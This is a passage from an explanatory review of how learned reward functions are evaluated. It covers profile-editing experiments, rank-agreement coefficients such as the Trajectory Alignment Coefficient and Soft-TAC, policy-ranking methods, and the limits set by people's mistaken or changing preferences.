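Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the others. Even without edits, predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than those from ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The next table shows what the edits added. The "live" settings produced the profiles that participants saw during the experiment. For the tuned settings, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the penalty strength afterwards, using other participants' data. In the last column, positive numbers mean that people preferred the profile with the edits.

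| Experiment and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned | Accuracy gain, live | Accuracy gain, synthetic participants, live | Preference for edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or delete | +4.5 | +1.8 | +3.7 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +5.7 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or delete | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.37 |

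Wojtowicz and colleagues highlight the film group that could confirm or delete inferences. These participants clearly preferred the edited profile, although it predicted their choices no better. The results for preference and accuracy differ more at the live settings, which are the fairer comparison because they produced the profiles that people judged. At those settings, all four groups preferred the edited profile, but only the first group in the table had a significant gain in accuracy.

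People may have liked the edited profile because they recognised their own corrections in it, or because the corrections were right about things that 20 choices couldn't test. Participants also rated one prediction from each model, on pairs where the two models usually disagreed, and all four groups favoured the edited model's prediction. These ratings give some support to the second explanation, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

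The synthetic participants allow a rare direct check of simulated users against people. Each had known true weights, cared strongly about two or three of the ten dimensions, chose according to the Bradley-Terry model and occasionally made mistakes when editing. Wojtowicz and colleagues could have reported cosine similarity for them, but used held-out accuracy and log-likelihood, so the accuracy figures can be compared with those for people.

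The simulation correctly predicted that named dimensions would help, but at the same settings it overstated the gain from edits at least twofold in every group. On dilemmas, the synthetic participants gained more from the five-level scale than from the simpler edits, but people gained more from the simpler edits. With only 50 synthetic participants per condition, the size of each difference is uncertain. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may systematically overstate or understate some dimensions, which the simulation's random slips don't reproduce.

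### Neural rewards and the data used to test them

For many learned rewards, a cosine between parameters would be meaningless even if the true reward were known. Take a very small neural network that computes a reward from one input x:

R(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 1 × max(0, −x)

The network has two internal units. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2, and the second has −1 for both. The parameters are (1, −1, 2, −1), with the input weights listed first. Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, −1, 2). The swap doesn't change the reward the network assigns to any input, but the cosine between the two lists is −0.86.

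Large networks have far more such rearrangements. An angle is still meaningful when two rewards are weighted sums of the same fixed features, even if a network produced those features. This is why Aouad and colleagues could measure the angle between 2,880-dimensional weight vectors. When training changes the whole network, researchers usually measure held-out accuracy instead.

Whether a good test score ensures good behaviour depends on the data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error above zero, a reward with that error can still lead to high regret under some data distributions.

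A learned reward can have a low average error on test data and still lead a robot to choose badly. For example, a robot might have to choose between a good trajectory with a true reward of 1 and a bad one with a true reward of 0, where the bad one makes up 1 percent of the test data. If the learned reward is correct for the good trajectory but gives the bad one 1.1, its average error is only 0.011. The robot still picks the bad trajectory and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

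With this data, an average error below 0.01 would rule out the mistake, because the learner would need at least that much error to make the bad trajectory look as good as the other. If the bad trajectory made up only 0.01 percent of the data, the error would have to be below 0.0001. So no single threshold for test error is safe for every dataset. An experimenter also needs to know how often the data include the behaviour that the robot might choose once it optimises the reward.

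### Agreement with a person's ranking

Another option is to have a person put several trajectories in order and compare their order with the one the reward gives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

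coefficient = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

This is Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation whose full formula corrects for ties. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the five choices in the first table would give 0.6 for both learners.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. The reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A sensible person would rather stay parked. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

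The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, whatever its consequences. Suppose another reward gives −1 for a safe trip and keeps the values as before for staying parked and crashing. It also gets one pair wrong and scores 0.67, but a car that optimises it always stays parked.

Rewards with a perfect score can also differ greatly. Any crash penalty above 90 would put all four options in the person's order. With a penalty of 91, the car would accept a crash risk of up to 9.9 percent rather than stay parked, but with a penalty of 10,000 it would accept only 0.1 percent. Distinguishing these rewards would require the person to rank gambles with other crash risks.

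But the coefficient has an advantage over the cosine. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient in tasks without a fixed end, provided that the options in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

One study tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants chose between two reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid and can't eat while it is thirsty. They saw 12 trajectories in what they were told was a domain expert's order, and picked the reward that fitted that order better. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward performed better than agents trained on the other. Participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the two rewards, 93 percent when they also saw the coefficients, and 95 percent when they saw a plot of the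 rankings as well.

The expert's ranking came from a formula, the number of time steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. The same formula decided which trained agents were better, so the study had a known objective. Participants could also do well just by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient. Their success rate suggests that, in these pairs, the reward that agreed more closely with the ranking usually trained the better agent, but it doesn't show that the coefficient captures what a person wants.

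The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used preferences from a real person. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of lunar lander clips, giving priority to landing on the pad. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of the pairs and tuned the eight reward weights themselves. All of them could check how their reward scored each pair of trajectories, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20 percent for the group that did not (p = 0.042).

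The second figure comes from only five participants. If its standard error of 0.20 was calculated over those five, one of them must have produced a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four produced rewards that hardly ever worked. A second participant with an equally successful reward would have roughly doubled the group's average.

Without ties, the coefficient is accuracy in another form, so both studies are also recent evidence that accuracy can predict behaviour. In 2022, however, Tien and colleagues found that policies trained on rewards with over 90 percent accuracy could still fail. The kind of reward may explain the difference. The practitioners worked with weighted sums of a few known features, while Tien and colleagues trained neural networks, which could pick up any regularity in the data. Muslimani and colleagues also took their clips from agents trained on different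 rewards, to make the behaviour more varied.

Tuning the weights by hand was slow, and participants changed them more than 40 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, which replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth value between 1 and −1. The loss from a confident mistake is bounded under Soft-TAC but can grow indefinitely under log-likelihood. They prove that, in the limit where the smooth values become exact agreements and disagreements, wrong answers don't change the best reward as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the same limit, all rewards that agree with every noise-free choice are equally good under the objective, so it doesn't distinguish between the crash penalties of 91 and 10,000 either. In their experiments on three standard control tasks, Soft-TAC matched or outperformed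 the usual loss.

### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, published at the 2026 AAAI conference, argue that agreement on pairs can't reliably separate an excellent reward from a moderately good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient uses a person's choices to build a series of gradually improving policies, then checks whether a candidate reward puts them in the right order:

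1. Train a starting policy to imitate the trajectories that the person rejected.
2. Treat the preferred trajectories as an expert's behaviour, and estimate from them how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
3. Repeatedly shift the policy towards the more valuable actions, and keep a selection of the policies along the way.
4. Run these policies, score their trajectories with the candidate reward, and compute the rank correlation between the resulting order and the order in which the method produced the policies. Average this over the starting points in the data.

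Suppose a task has a single decision between two actions with estimated values of 1 and 0, and the starting policy picks each half the time. With a standard step size, the next three policies pick the higher-valued action 73, 88 and 95 percent of the time. A candidate reward that favours this action puts all four policies in the right order and scores 1, while a reward that favours the other action scores −1. In a task with many decisions, a reward that is right about some and wrong about others can score in between.

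The method needs neither a true reward nor a separate policy trained on each candidate reward. It trains one series of policies and uses it for every candidate. Wang and colleagues report that, in grid worlds and a continuous control task, the coefficient reflected the quality of rewards better than existing measures did.

The guarantee that each policy improves on the last depends on the strong assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert who acts optimally under the true reward. This is plausible if people compare expert demonstrations with failures. It is much less plausible in the robot studies, where the preferred trajectory is only the better of two and both may be poor. If a person compares ten pairs of bad drives, the ten preferred drives are also bad. The series of policies would then move towards bad driving, and a reward that ranks better driving higher could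 get a lower coefficient.

### Mistaken choices and changed minds

These measures all use something the person said or did as the standard, and that standard can be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their coefficient may mislead if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. In the ten-person study in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, for example, the researchers asked participants to aim for safe and efficient driving, but two people's learned weights were more tolerant of collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second regarded some collisions on the screen as near misses.

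A learner that predicted the second person's next answers perfectly would have learned their misreading of the animation. Held-out choices can't reveal this, because the person misreads the test questions too. Showing them the final trajectory in the same animation may not reveal it either. In this case, the misreading came to light because the participant explained it, not because of any score.

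People can object to an inference when it is written out, but a learner that accepts the objection may score worse. Suppose someone keeps choosing action films out of habit and deletes the inference that they like action. If they are right, a profile that follows the correction describes them better but predicts their habitual choices worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the weight given to edits by how well the model predicted choices, so choices took precedence whenever the two conflicted.

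The wording and timing of the questions also limit what a score can show. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked which film people would rather watch "right now", and which action in a dilemma was "more ethical or understandable". The first answer may change by the next evening, and the second is a moral judgement, which may differ from what the person would do. The median film session lasted about ten minutes, so the film accuracy figures describe how well a model predicts other choices from the same short session. A second session weeks later would show whether the predictions still hold. If a person's answers had changed, the experimenter would still need to determine whether the person had made a mistake the first time or had since changed their mind.
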